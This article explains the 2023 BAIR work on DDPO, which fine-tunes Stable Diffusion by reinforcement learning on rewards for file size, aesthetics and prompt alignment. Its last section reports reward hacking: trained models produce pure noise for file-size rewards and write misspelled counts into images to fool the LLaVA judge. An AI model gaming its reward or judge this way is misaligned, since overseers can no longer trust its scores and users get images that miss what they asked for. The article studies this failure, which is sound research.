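# Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning: the 2023 BAIR Blog Post on DDPO

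## Image generators before DDPO and the problem the post addressed

"Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning" is a 2023 post on the BAIR Blog, where students, postdocs and faculty of the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab write about their findings for experts and the general public, according to Robohub's *BAIR Blog* page. Kevin Black and colleagues describe denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), a way to fine-tune an image generator by reinforcement learning. The generator makes images, a reward function scores each finished image, and training makes high-scoring images more likely. The post presents a paper of the same title, which Black, Michael Janner, Yilun Du, Ilya Kostrikov and Sergey Levine put online on 22 May 2023. They presented a version at a machine learning workshop that year and published the paper at the International Conference on Learning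 Representations (ICLR) in 2024. The post's main claim, as quoted in The Decoder's *New method improves Stable Diffusion without training data*, is that the method "goes beyond pattern-matching" and does not necessarily need any training data. Its main warning is that, on all four tasks tested, training past a certain point raised the reward but destroyed every meaningful part of the image.

### How a diffusion model learns and draws

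A diffusion model generates a sample, such as an image, by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) showed that such models could produce high-quality images. Later text-to-image systems build on its method, including Stable Diffusion, the openly available model that Black and colleagues fine-tuned.

The recipe begins by spoiling images on purpose. It takes a training image $x_0$ and mixes in Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve, a fresh one for every value in the image) over many small steps. Nobody has to carry out these steps one at a time, because a single formula gives the result after $t$ of them:

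$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps and raised the variance of the added noise from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. On that schedule, the original image still has a weight of about 0.28 at step 500, but less than 0.01 at step 1,000, when almost only noise remains.

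Training then consists of a guessing task. The procedure picks a random image, a random step $t$ and random noise, builds $x_t$, and has a neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ estimate the noise in it. The loss is the squared error of the estimate:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\rVert^2\right]$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters and $c$ for the text prompt, which text-to-image models take as an extra input (the 2020 models took no text).

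To draw a picture, the model starts from pure noise $x_T$ and works backwards. At each denoising step the network's noise estimate gives a mean $\mu_\theta$, a slightly cleaner version of the current image, and the sampler adds a little fresh noise around it. In symbols, each step is a Gaussian distribution:

$$p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = \mathcal{N}\left(x_{t-1};\ \mu_\theta(x_t, c, t),\ \sigma_t^2 I\right)$$

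Ho and colleagues fixed the variance $\sigma_t^2$ in advance, so the network learns only the mean. Each step is a Gaussian with a known mean and variance, so its log-probability is exactly $-\lVert x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_t^2$ plus a constant. The probability of the finished image, $p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)$, has no such formula, because many different chains of noisier images could have ended in the same picture and computing it would mean adding up the probabilities of all of them. Ho and colleagues therefore derived an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the data and trained on a simplified version of it, the squared-error loss above, which omits the weights of the different steps.

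### Imitating data and pursuing a goal

Likelihood measures how well a model imitates its training data, based on the probability it gives to those pictures. Training for likelihood is an indirect way to get good pictures, as the 2020 results suggested. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, training on the likelihood bound gave a slightly better bound than training on the simplified loss (3.70 bits per dimension against 3.75; lower is better). But the simplified loss gave far better images, with an FID of 3.17 against 13.51. FID is a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better here too. Ho and colleagues also found that most of the information their models used to encode an image described details too fine for a viewer to notice.

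The gap widens when the user wants something that the data do not single out. Black and colleagues' plainest example is file size. People rarely caption a picture with its file size, so a model that has learned from captions cannot be prompted to produce a small file. In other cases the user can describe the desired image, but the model often fails to follow the prompt. On their project page, Black and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion tends to struggle with animals doing human things, such as a bear washing dishes. A scientist who uses a diffusion model to design molecules might want an effective drug, and resemblance to known molecules is at best a means to that goal.

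Reinforcement learning starts from the goal and describes the problem as a series of decisions. The *state* is the situation in which a decision is made, and the *action* is what the decision-maker does. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The *reward* is a number that follows an action, and a *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

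The simplest way to fit an image generator into this scheme is to call the prompt the state, the finished image the action and the generator the policy. A trajectory is then one decision long, and the objective is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c),\ x_0 \sim p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)}\left[r(x_0, c)\right]$$

where $r$ is the reward function. The images in this average come from the model itself. In ordinary diffusion training they come from a dataset. This is the sense in which the post could speak of doing without training data: fine-tuning needs prompts and a way of scoring, and no example pictures. Stable Diffusion had of course already learned from an enormous dataset, and a reward function may have needed human ratings of its own.

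### Reward-weighted training

Three months before the DDPO paper, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, had trained Stable Diffusion towards a goal of this kind. They wanted it to respect the number, colour and background that a prompt specifies, as in "two green dogs in a city". They generated 27,528 images from about 2,700 prompts and had people mark each one as good or bad. Counting was the weak spot: labelers marked 61% of the images for counting prompts as bad, against 21% for colour prompts. (The team balanced the good and bad labels in the set, so these are not plain failure rates, but the difference is large.)

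Lee and colleagues used the labels to train a reward function, a small network that predicts the human label from numerical summaries of the image and the prompt. They then fine-tuned the generator on its own images, multiplying each image's log-likelihood by its predicted reward so that higher-scoring images counted for more. They also added a second term to the loss, for ordinary training on 625,000 images from the web, to keep the model from overfitting to its own output.

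The fine-tuned model followed prompts better than the original. Nine raters compared the two models on each of 120 test prompts, and in half of the comparisons at least seven raters said the fine-tuned model matched the prompt better. The original did slightly better on image quality, where at least seven raters preferred it in 15% of comparisons and the fine-tuned model in 10%. The web images were important for image quality. When the team trained only on the human-labelled images, the average reward rose from 0.43 to 0.69, but FID worsened from 13.97 to 26.59. When they added more unlabelled samples and the web images, the reward reached 0.79 and FID improved to 16.76.

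One of their comparisons suggests that the training itself had a limited benefit. Lee and colleagues also took the original model, generated 16 images per prompt and kept the four with the highest predicted reward. This selection won by the seven-vote margin in 46% of comparisons with the original, with no loss of image quality. Compared directly with selection, the fine-tuned model won on prompt alignment, 20% to 10%, but lost on quality, 3% to 20%. Training still had a practical advantage, because selection requires generating four times as many images as one keeps, every time. Lee and colleagues expected that full reinforcement learning might do better, since it draws new samples as the model changes, but they left it to future work because it usually takes a lot of tuning.

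Black and colleagues treated this method as a single round of a more general procedure, reward-weighted regression (RWR). It samples images from the current model, trains on them with the ordinary diffusion loss while giving better-rewarded images more weight, and then samples again from the improved model. The objective, written here with the noise-prediction loss, is

$$L_{\text{RWR}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[w(x_0, c)\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\rVert^2\right]$$

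with $x_0$ drawn from the model as it stood at the start of the round. Black and colleagues considered two choices for the weight $w$:

$$w_{\text{exp}}(x_0, c) = \tfrac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\beta\, r(x_0, c)\right), \qquad w_{\text{threshold}}(x_0, c) = \mathbf{1}\left[r(x_0, c) \ge C\right]$$

In the exponential version, $Z$ is a normalizing constant and $\beta$ sets how strongly the weights favour the best images. Suppose three images have rewards of 5, 6 and 7. With $\beta = 1$, their weights are in the ratio 1 : 2.7 : 7.4. With $\beta = 5$, the third image's weight is about 22,000 times the first's. The threshold version keeps only the images whose reward is at least $C$. With $C = 6.5$, only the third image would stay in the training set.

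RWR is attractive because it leaves the diffusion training code almost unchanged. It maximizes the reward only roughly, however, and for two separate reasons.

One limitation comes from the weighting and would remain even if the likelihood of an image were easy to compute. Exponential weights correspond to the policy that earns the most reward while staying close to the old one, where closeness means a small KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. That policy is the old one with every image's probability multiplied by $\exp(\beta r)$ and the total rescaled to 1, and weighted training fits the model to it. Each round therefore moves the model towards a reweighted version of its previous output distribution. The fit also depends on the sample, so an excellent image that the old model almost never produces will probably not appear in the batch,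 and then it has no influence.

The other reason is that the argument about reweighting assumes training raises the weighted log-likelihood of the images, but the diffusion loss only bounds that likelihood. The gap between the bound and the true value may differ from image to image and change during training, so a lower loss on a well-rewarded image does not guarantee a matching rise in its probability. The problem is worse for bad images, because raising an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood does not force the negative log-likelihood itself to rise. Giving an image a negative weight is therefore not a safe way to teach the model to avoid it, though both of the weights above are zero or positive. Black and colleagues concluded that RWR, applied to diffusion models, has no proper theoretical justification and optimizes the reward only very approximately.

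Later work has weakened this second objection in practice. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) keeps the pretraining loss and weights each image by its advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the expected reward. It converged up to 34 times faster than Flow-GRPO, a newer policy gradient method that, like DDPO, works with the individual steps of the sampling trajectory. The same paper found that DDPO amounts to denoising training with noisy targets, which slows learning. In *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026), training with likelihood estimates from the bound reached 0.95 on GenEval, a test of whether images contain what the prompt describes, about 4.7 times faster than Flow-GRPO when sampling was deterministic, but only 1.2 times faster when the sampler added noise at each step. *V-GRPO* (2026) also replaces the log-likelihood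 with the pretraining loss, and uses extra techniques to reduce the variance of the estimate. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026) uses a reward-weighted form of the pretraining loss instead of likelihoods, and matches or beats the trajectory-based methods it was compared with on images and video. These methods differ from the RWR of 2023 in more than the loss, but their results make it hard to maintain that a loss must be based on an exact likelihood to optimise reward well.

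### A policy gradient with imitation as its goal

By January 2023, Fan and Lee had also published a method that did not need the likelihood of the finished image. In *Optimizing DDPM Sampling with Shortcut Fine-Tuning* (2023), they set out to make diffusion models faster. Sampling in 1,000 steps is slow, but a model that imitates the gradual removal of noise produces poor images in only 10 steps, because a few large Gaussian steps cannot follow the same path. Fan and Lee proposed judging the model only by its final images instead of making it imitate that path.

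Their judge is a critic, a second network trained to tell generated images from real ones (the usual name for such a network is a discriminator). It gives generated images high values $f(x_0)$ and real images low ones, and the generator trains to bring its own values down, so that $-f$ plays the part of a reward. Fan and Lee treated each denoising step as an action that chooses the next, less noisy image, with no reward until the last step. They proved that, under mild assumptions and with the best possible critic, the gradient of the distance between generated and real images is then a policy gradient:

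$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(x_0)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)\right]$$

Policy gradient methods make actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them, and the formula applies this to each step. The term $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)$ is the change in the parameters that would make a particular step more probable, and $f(x_0)$ determines the size and direction of the update. Every term involves a single Gaussian step, whose probability is known exactly. The formula also uses only the critic's value for the finished image, which avoids backpropagating through the critic and all the steps before it, a process that uses a lot of memory and can be numerically unstable. The resulting gradient estimate is noisier, and Fan and Lee reduced the noise by subtracting from each value a prediction of it made from the half-finished image.

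With 10 steps, their fine-tuned sampler reached an FID of 2.28 on CIFAR-10, compared with 16.33 for the best competing 10-step sampler in their comparison and 3.03 for the original model with all 1,000 steps. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, the figures were 2.01, 20.60 and 3.26. The images were small, at most 64 pixels on a side, and the models took no text prompts.

Fan and Lee described their work as, to their knowledge, the first use of reinforcement learning to train diffusion models. The goal was still to match a dataset, since the critic compares the output with the dataset and its score is best when the two are indistinguishable. But the gradient formula doesn't depend on that goal, so any rule that assigns a number to a finished image could replace $f$, even one as crude as file size.

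## How DDPO works and what it achieved in 2023

Black and colleagues followed Fan and Lee's derivation but replaced the critic with an arbitrary reward function, and called the resulting family of methods denoising diffusion policy optimization.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

RWR treats the whole image as one decision. DDPO treats every denoising step as a decision of its own, and the terms of reinforcement learning then take on different meanings:

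| Term | RWR | DDPO |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt $c$ | The prompt $c$, the step number $t$ and the current noisy image $x_t$ |
| Action | The finished image $x_0$ | The next, slightly less noisy image $x_{t-1}$ |
| Policy | $p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)$ | $p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$ |
| Reward | $r(x_0, c)$ | $r(x_0, c)$ for the step that produces $x_0$, and 0 for every earlier step |
| Decisions per image | 1 | 50 |

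A trajectory begins with a prompt from the training list and an image of pure noise. Each action fully determines the next state, which consists of the same prompt, the next step number and the image the model has just produced. Only the last step brings a reward, so the total reward for a trajectory is $r(x_0, c)$, and the objective $J(\theta)$ is the same as before.

The difference lies in the probabilities that training has to calculate. RWR would need the probability of the finished image, the sum over all possible chains that is impractical to compute:

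$$p_\theta(x_0 \mid c) = \int p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; dx_{1:T}$$

DDPO avoids this integral, because the sampler can record the chain of images it actually went through, and the log-probability of that one chain is a sum of Gaussian terms:

$$\log p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c) = \log p(x_T) - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\lVert x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta(x_t, c, t)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}$$

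The policy gradient needs only this sum. The expected reward is an average over chains, and the derivative of a chain's probability equals that probability times the derivative of its logarithm. The starting noise drops out because its distribution does not depend on $\theta$. What remains is the first version of the method, DDPO-SF (for "score function", the derivative of a log-probability):

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\right]$$

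DDPO, like Fan and Lee's formula, uses the reward only as a number, so the reward can come from a JPEG encoder or a comparison between two sentences. The drawback is that the same number multiplies all 50 steps, including those that contributed nothing to the result, and only averaging over many images can distinguish the useful steps.

### Reusing a batch of images

The average in DDPO-SF runs over trajectories from the current model. Each round produces 256 images, and after a single update they come from a model that no longer exists. DDPO-IS (for "importance sampling") makes four updates from the same 256 images, 64 at a time. It corrects for the difference between the model that drew the images, with parameters $\theta_{\text{old}}$, and the present one:

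$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}$$

At the first update every ratio $\rho_t$ is exactly 1, so the correction matters only for the other three updates. It is approximate because it adjusts each step separately and does not account for the different half-finished images a changed model would produce. The estimate therefore gets worse as the difference between the two models grows.

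To keep them close, DDPO-IS borrows a device from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (PPO). With $A$ for the normalized reward, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t A,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\right)\right]$$

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range by the nearer end of the range. Because of the minimum, the rule works in one direction only. Once a ratio has left the range in the direction that improves the objective, further movement brings no gain and the gradient is zero. If the ratio has moved the wrong way, the gradient remains and can bring it back. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty, on a scale where a random policy scores 0.

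Black and colleagues also normalized the rewards separately for each prompt, subtracting the running mean of that prompt's past rewards and dividing by their running standard deviation. A small example shows why they did this per prompt. Suppose two images for a hard prompt score 4 and 6, and two for an easy prompt score 8 and 10. Normalizing within each prompt turns both pairs into −1 and +1, so training favours the better image of each pair. Normalizing all four scores together gives −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, so the better image for the hard prompt gets a negative weight and the worse image for the easy prompt gets a positive one.

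In *PRDP*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained DDPO on 45 prompts and found that removing either clipping or per-prompt normalization made it unstable.

### One step in one dimension

Take a single number in the image at a single denoising step. The model's mean for it is 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.1, and the sampler happens to draw 0.3. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the mean is

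$$\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma^2} = \frac{0.3 - 0.2}{0.01} = 10$$

If the finished image has a normalized reward of +1.5, the step contributes +15 and the update raises the mean towards 0.3, making such a draw more likely. If the normalized reward is −0.5, the step contributes −5 and the update lowers the mean, away from 0.3. In a real network, backpropagation passes these contributions on to the parameters, which all steps and prompts share.

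Now suppose that an update has moved the mean to 0.2001. The ratio is $\exp\left((0.1^2 - 0.0999^2)/0.02\right)$, or about 1.001. Black and colleagues used a clip range of 0.0001, so this ratio is outside the permitted interval of 0.9999 to 1.0001. If the reward is +1.5, clipping stops any further push on this step. If it is −0.5, the mean has moved the wrong way, and the gradient of −5 still pushes it back. In this example, the mean reaches the limit after a shift of 0.00001. PPO's usual clip range of 0.2 would allow a shift of about 0.02, roughly 2,000 times as large.

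The paper notes only that DDPO needed a very small range compared with standard reinforcement learning tasks. A convention in the code may be part of the explanation. Stable Diffusion denoises a compressed version of the image that consists of 16,384 numbers, and the ratio for a step is properly the product of the ratios for all of them. The more numbers there are, the more easily this product leaves a fixed range, as *Beyond Fixed Morphologies* (2025) shows for Gaussian policies. But the PyTorch version of DDPO by Black (2023) and Hugging Face's team averages the numbers' log-probabilities instead of adding them. A limit of 0.0001 on the average lets the sum change by about 1.6, which changes the probability of the whole step by a factor of about five. If the original experiments used the same convention, the limit was much looser than the figure of 0.0001 suggests.

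Users can still fine-tune Stable Diffusion with DDPO by following Hugging Face's guide, *Reinforcement learning training with DDPO*. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) describes the same clipping rule in newer methods, which estimate a ratio from the regression loss instead of calculating one for each step.

### The four reward functions

According to the post, as quoted by The Decoder, the possibilities "are limited only by the quality and creativity of your reward function". Black and colleagues tried four reward functions.

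Two of the rewards use file size. All images are 512 by 512 pixels, so the size of the JPEG file depends only on how well the image compresses. The *compressibility* reward is the negative of the file size in kilobytes, and the *incompressibility* reward is the file size itself. These rewards have little practical use, but they are exact and take little compute.

For *aesthetic quality*, the reward is the output of the LAION aesthetic predictor, a linear model that takes an image's CLIP embedding (a numerical summary) and predicts how people would rate the image from 1 to 10. According to the DDPO paper, the predictor was trained on 176,000 human ratings. Those were ratings of AI-generated images, and Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, lists 15,000 logos and 250,000 photographs as further sources for the predictor's second version. Schuhmann chose the linear model because the images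 it ranked highest looked best to him, although larger networks he tried had slightly lower prediction errors. He also reports that the developers of Stable Diffusion trained its first version on images that the predictor had scored 5 or higher, so the base model had already learned from images selected by the same predictor that DDPO then used as a reward.

The reward for *prompt alignment* takes more steps. The training program sends each finished image to LLaVA, a vision-language model, with the question "what is happening in this image?". LLaVA answers with a short description. BERTScore, a measure of similarity between sentences by Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, then compares the description with the prompt. A language network turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence, so that related expressions end up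 close together. Black and colleagues used the recall version of the score. With $\mathbf{c}_i$ for the vectors of the prompt and $\mathbf{d}_j$ for those of the description, all of length 1, it is

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\ \mathbf{c}_i^{\top}\mathbf{d}_j$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the prompt. Each token of the prompt looks for its closest counterpart in the description, and the reward is the average closeness. Suppose the prompt is "a dolphin riding a bike" and LLaVA describes a dolphin leaping out of the sea. The word "dolphin" has a good match, but "riding" and "bike" do not, and the score falls. Further details in the description carry no direct penalty, since the average runs only over the prompt.

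Scoring images by LLaVA's descriptions replaces human labelling, which Lee and colleagues had needed for tens of thousands of images. However, it rewards only what LLaVA can recognize and includes in its descriptions.

### DDPO against reward-weighted regression

The January 2024 version of *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* gives the final results and replaces an earlier, faulty set of aesthetic scores. All the main experiments started from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and changed only its denoising network, not its text encoder or image decoder. The prompts for the file-size tasks came from the 398 animal categories in ImageNet, a standard image collection. The aesthetic task used 45 common animals.

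Repeated training had to account for classifier-free guidance. In this technique, Stable Diffusion normally makes two noise estimates at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference between them. With the guidance weight of 5 used here, the combined estimate is five times the prompted estimate minus four times the unprompted one. When the team trained RWR on the prompted estimate alone, the first round went well but later rounds deteriorated, probably because the two estimates were no longer compatible. Training on the combined estimate solved the problem.

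Black and colleagues compared the methods by the reward each reached for a given number of scored images, because scoring often takes the most resources in practice. DDPO clearly outperformed RWR on compressibility, incompressibility and aesthetic quality. DDPO-IS did slightly better than DDPO-SF, probably because it makes four updates per round. The two weightings of RWR performed about equally well.

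However, RWR and DDPO differed in how often they collected new images as well as in their algorithms. RWR collected 10,000 images per round and DDPO only 256, so 50,000 images gave RWR five rounds and DDPO nearly 200. DDPO might have won only because it trained on fresher images. To test this, the team ran RWR with smaller, more frequent rounds. This helped up to a point and then made the results worse, and RWR never reached DDPO's eventual performance at any setting. Fresher data are therefore unlikely to explain DDPO's whole advantage. The test did not cover later methods that also weight the pretraining loss by reward, some of which learn faster than policy gradients.

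The models trained to produce small files removed the background and smoothed what was left. Those trained to produce large files added sharp edges and fine-grained noise, which JPEG compresses poorly. Those trained for aesthetic quality turned natural-looking animals into artistic drawings, which fits the predictor's training data, where the images people had rated highest were mostly artworks.

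### Training the model or steering each image

If the reward function is a differentiable network, as the aesthetic predictor is, it can also be used to guide image generation without changing the generator. *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models* (2023) does this with any off-the-shelf network. Because such networks are trained on clean images and work poorly on noisy ones, the method applies the network to the generator's current estimate of the finished image, then uses the gradient of the network's output to correct the denoising step.

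Black and colleagues compared the two approaches with the aesthetic predictor as the guide. They averaged 50 images for the prompt "wolf":

| Method | Aesthetic score (± one standard error) |
|---|---|
| Unchanged Stable Diffusion | 5.95 ± 0.03 |
| Universal guidance | 6.14 ± 0.05 |
| DDPO-IS after 20,000 reward queries | 6.63 ± 0.03 |

DDPO's gain of 0.68 is more than three times the 0.19 from guidance. The team tested only one prompt because guidance took almost two minutes per image on an A100 graphics processor, compared with four seconds for ordinary generation. One prompt is weak evidence for a general ranking, especially since "wolf" is among the 45 animals in the aesthetic training set. The guidance settings were also those recommended for a different task, style transfer. DDPO, however, must be trained first. At four seconds each, generating 20,000 training images takes about 22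 hours on one such processor, not counting the updates. DDPO's more lasting advantage is that it works with rewards that have no usable derivative, such as file size.

### A dolphin on a bicycle

For prompt alignment, Black and colleagues combined the 45 animals with three activities (riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes) to make 135 prompts. After they trained the model with DDPO-IS, the sample images matched the prompts much better, though most also became more like cartoons.

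The most interesting case is "a dolphin riding a bike", which improved even though the original model never managed to draw it. Policy gradients can only strengthen what the model already produces occasionally, so a prompt with no successes would not be expected to improve. Black and colleagues attribute the improvement to the other prompts, arguing that what the model learned from dogs and bears on bicycles carried over to dolphins through shared parameters. They argue that this prompt would have been unlikely to improve if they had trained on it alone, but they report no such run. The prompt may also have had some signal of its own, because BERTScore gives partial credit and an image of a dolphin beside a bicycle could have scored higher than one of a dolphin in the sea.

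The measured improvement is harder to interpret than the pictures. Zhang and colleagues found that BERTScore values occupy only a small part of their theoretical range, and proposed rescaling them to make them easier to read. Black and colleagues accordingly warn that a small change in the score can reflect a large difference in relevance. This hardly matters for training, because the per-prompt normalization stretches the differences, but it matters a good deal for evaluation. Although the average score rose for each activity, the size of the rise does not show how many more images had the right animal doing the right thing. The alignment experiment also had no human raters, such as the nine Lee and colleagues had used, and no separate measure of success, so the only numerical evidence of improvement was the reward used to train the model.

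### Transfer to new prompts

Training also affected the models' outputs on prompts outside their training sets. The aesthetic model's average reward rose strongly on 38 new animals and less on 50 everyday objects, such as toasters and coffee cups. For alignment, the evidence is sample images. The trained model drew a capybara washing dishes, where only the animal was new, and a duck taking an exam, where only the activity was new. The project page for *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* adds cases where both are new, such as a giraffe playing basketball, and shows much weaker transfer to objects, such as an apple playing soccer.

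Black and colleagues compared this generalization with that of language models, where fine-tuning on instructions almost entirely in English also improves performance in other languages. Their own finding is narrower, because a shift towards artistic drawing is a change of style that could carry over to pictures of a toaster without the model getting any better at interpreting prompts. The picture of a duck taking an exam is better evidence of a general ability to combine subjects and activities, but selected pictures don't show how often the model succeeds.

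The experiments also did not test whether DDPO can learn from the wide range of prompts that real users write. Deng and colleagues tried this with two reward functions trained on human preferences, HPSv2 and PickScore. DDPO worked well on 45 prompts of the form "A painting of a deer", raising the HPSv2 score from 0.286 to 0.340, but it failed on more than 100,000 varied prompts. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the trained model scored below the original Stable Diffusion, and some of its images were irrelevant to the prompt or plain noise. Deng and colleagues attributed the failure mainly to the way rewards were normalized. Each prompt came up only about five times during training, too few to estimate its average reward, so the algorithm had to use one average for all prompts.

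Their own method, which learns to predict the difference in reward between two images for the same prompt, stayed stable on the large set. But they were comparing DDPO with their own proposal, and more tuning might have helped DDPO. The same caution applies to *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025), which also tests its own method against others. That method, which fine-tunes Stable Diffusion v2 on selected high-reward samples, scored better than policy gradient methods on popular text-to-image benchmarks.

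## How the trained models exploited their rewards

Each of DDPO's four reward functions stood in for something that a person might want from an image, and training could raise the number without delivering the thing itself. *Reward overoptimization* is training that keeps raising the reward after the outputs have stopped being useful. Write $r$ for the reward and $u$ for an image's actual value to the user. Training from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with parameters $\theta_1$ to a later one with $\theta_2$ is overoptimization if

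$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta_2}[r] > \mathbb{E}_{\theta_1}[r] \quad \text{but} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\theta_2}[u] < \mathbb{E}_{\theta_1}[u]$$

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines the term this way and treats it as an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure becomes less informative once people optimize for it.

$u$ is hard to measure. In experiments on language models, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the gold reward in those experiments rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and then declined. Gao and colleagues regard overoptimization as a special case of specification gaming, also known as reward hacking. Black and colleagues, who call overoptimization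 "reward exploitation", had no gold measure for their images. They judged by eye whether a model had moved too far from the original to be useful, and considered it overoptimized if it had.

### File size

On the project page for *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black and colleagues use both file-size tasks to illustrate the loss of meaningful content. When they trained for large files, the model ended up producing high-frequency noise, in which values change sharply from one pixel to the next.

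The way JPEG works explains why. The encoder divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns from smooth to fine, and rounds the amounts. Amounts that round to zero take up almost no space. Nearly all of them do in a patch of clear sky, so a single flat colour makes a very small file, while random noise makes a very large one because few of its amounts round to zero. The reward doesn't depend on the prompt, so a square of noise gets the same reward whether the user asked for a wolf or a beetle. The animals probably survived the early rounds only because training started from a model that already drew them, and because the model could first raise its reward substantially by changing backgrounds and textures.

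Whether this counts as exploitation is debatable and depends on what $u$ means. The reward measured file size accurately, and training did what the reward function specified. The animal disappeared because the reward did not include it, although the team wanted it kept. The noise is a clear case of overoptimization if $u$ means "a large file that still shows the animal", and Black and colleagues list it as an example of reward exploitation. But if $u$ means only file size, then $r$ and $u$ are the same and overoptimization cannot occur.

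This distinction affects which remedy might work. Measuring file size more accurately would not have kept the animals recognizable, but adding a second reward term for recognizable animals might have. That term would require a model to judge the images, and such a model can be fooled.

### Counting turtles

Black and colleagues found that a model trained on prompts of the form "n animals" could exploit its reward by putting text in the image. The reward was the same LLaVA and BERTScore one used for the dolphin on a bicycle. After training, one sample showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas", and they report that LLaVA read such writing as the requested number. They call this a typographic attack, the usual term for fooling an image-reading model with writing placed in the image.

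The picture affects the reward only through LLaVA's description, and LLaVA is not told to count. Suppose it answers "turtles swimming in the sea". The word "turtles" in the prompt has an excellent match in the description, but "six" has a poor one. With invented closeness values of 1.0 and 0.6, the score is 0.8. If LLaVA answers "six turtles swimming in the sea", both words match and the score rises to 1.0, whatever led LLaVA to include "six".

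The model can earn a high reward by drawing exactly six turtles. This is hard for Stable Diffusion, and counting had also been the weak spot in Lee and colleagues' human ratings. The model can also draw any number of turtles and add something that LLaVA reads as "six". The policy gradient can't distinguish the two because it receives a single number per image. Per-prompt normalization may also have encouraged this shortcut. If one turtle picture with half-legible lettering scores slightly above the others, normalization turns the small difference into a clearly positive weight, and training makes such lettering more common. The spelling never has to become correct as long as LLaVA accepts it. This route is likely and requires no plan to deceive, though Black and colleagues do not describe the intermediate stages.

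The user's intent is clear in the turtle example, unlike in the noise example. The prompt asked for six turtles, but the image showed eight and still received a high reward. This is exploitation in the strict sense, because training produced images that the judge scored incorrectly.

Black and colleagues give examples but do not report how often the trained model wrote the number and how often it drew the right number of animals. The reward curve could not have shown the difference. The sample pictures for the three activities are more reassuring because they show animals on bicycles rather than captions about them.

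### The drift towards cartoons

Training for prompt alignment also made nearly all the samples more like cartoons or artwork, although no part of the reward concerned style. Black and colleagues suspect that the original training data are responsible. A photorealistic picture of a bear washing dishes would be extremely rare, but the scene would fit in a children's book. A model that learns to produce such scenes may therefore also learn the style they usually appear in.

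Invented figures show how strong this effect could be. Suppose the original model draws a cartoon 10% of the time and a realistic picture 90% of the time, and that 20% of the cartoons but only 2% of the realistic pictures show the bear washing dishes. Out of 1,000 images, 20 cartoons and 18 realistic pictures succeed. Training only on these successes would raise the share of cartoons from 10% to about 53% in one round, even if style had no effect on the judge's scores.

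However, the image's style may have affected LLaVA's scores. LLaVA might describe a simple drawing with clear outlines more reliably than a cluttered realistic scene, in which case a cartoon would score higher than a photograph with the same content. Different reward functions can lead to different styles. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion on the same 45 animal names with three different rewards and got quite different images. One reward, HPSv2, generally led to more colourful and less photorealistic pictures.

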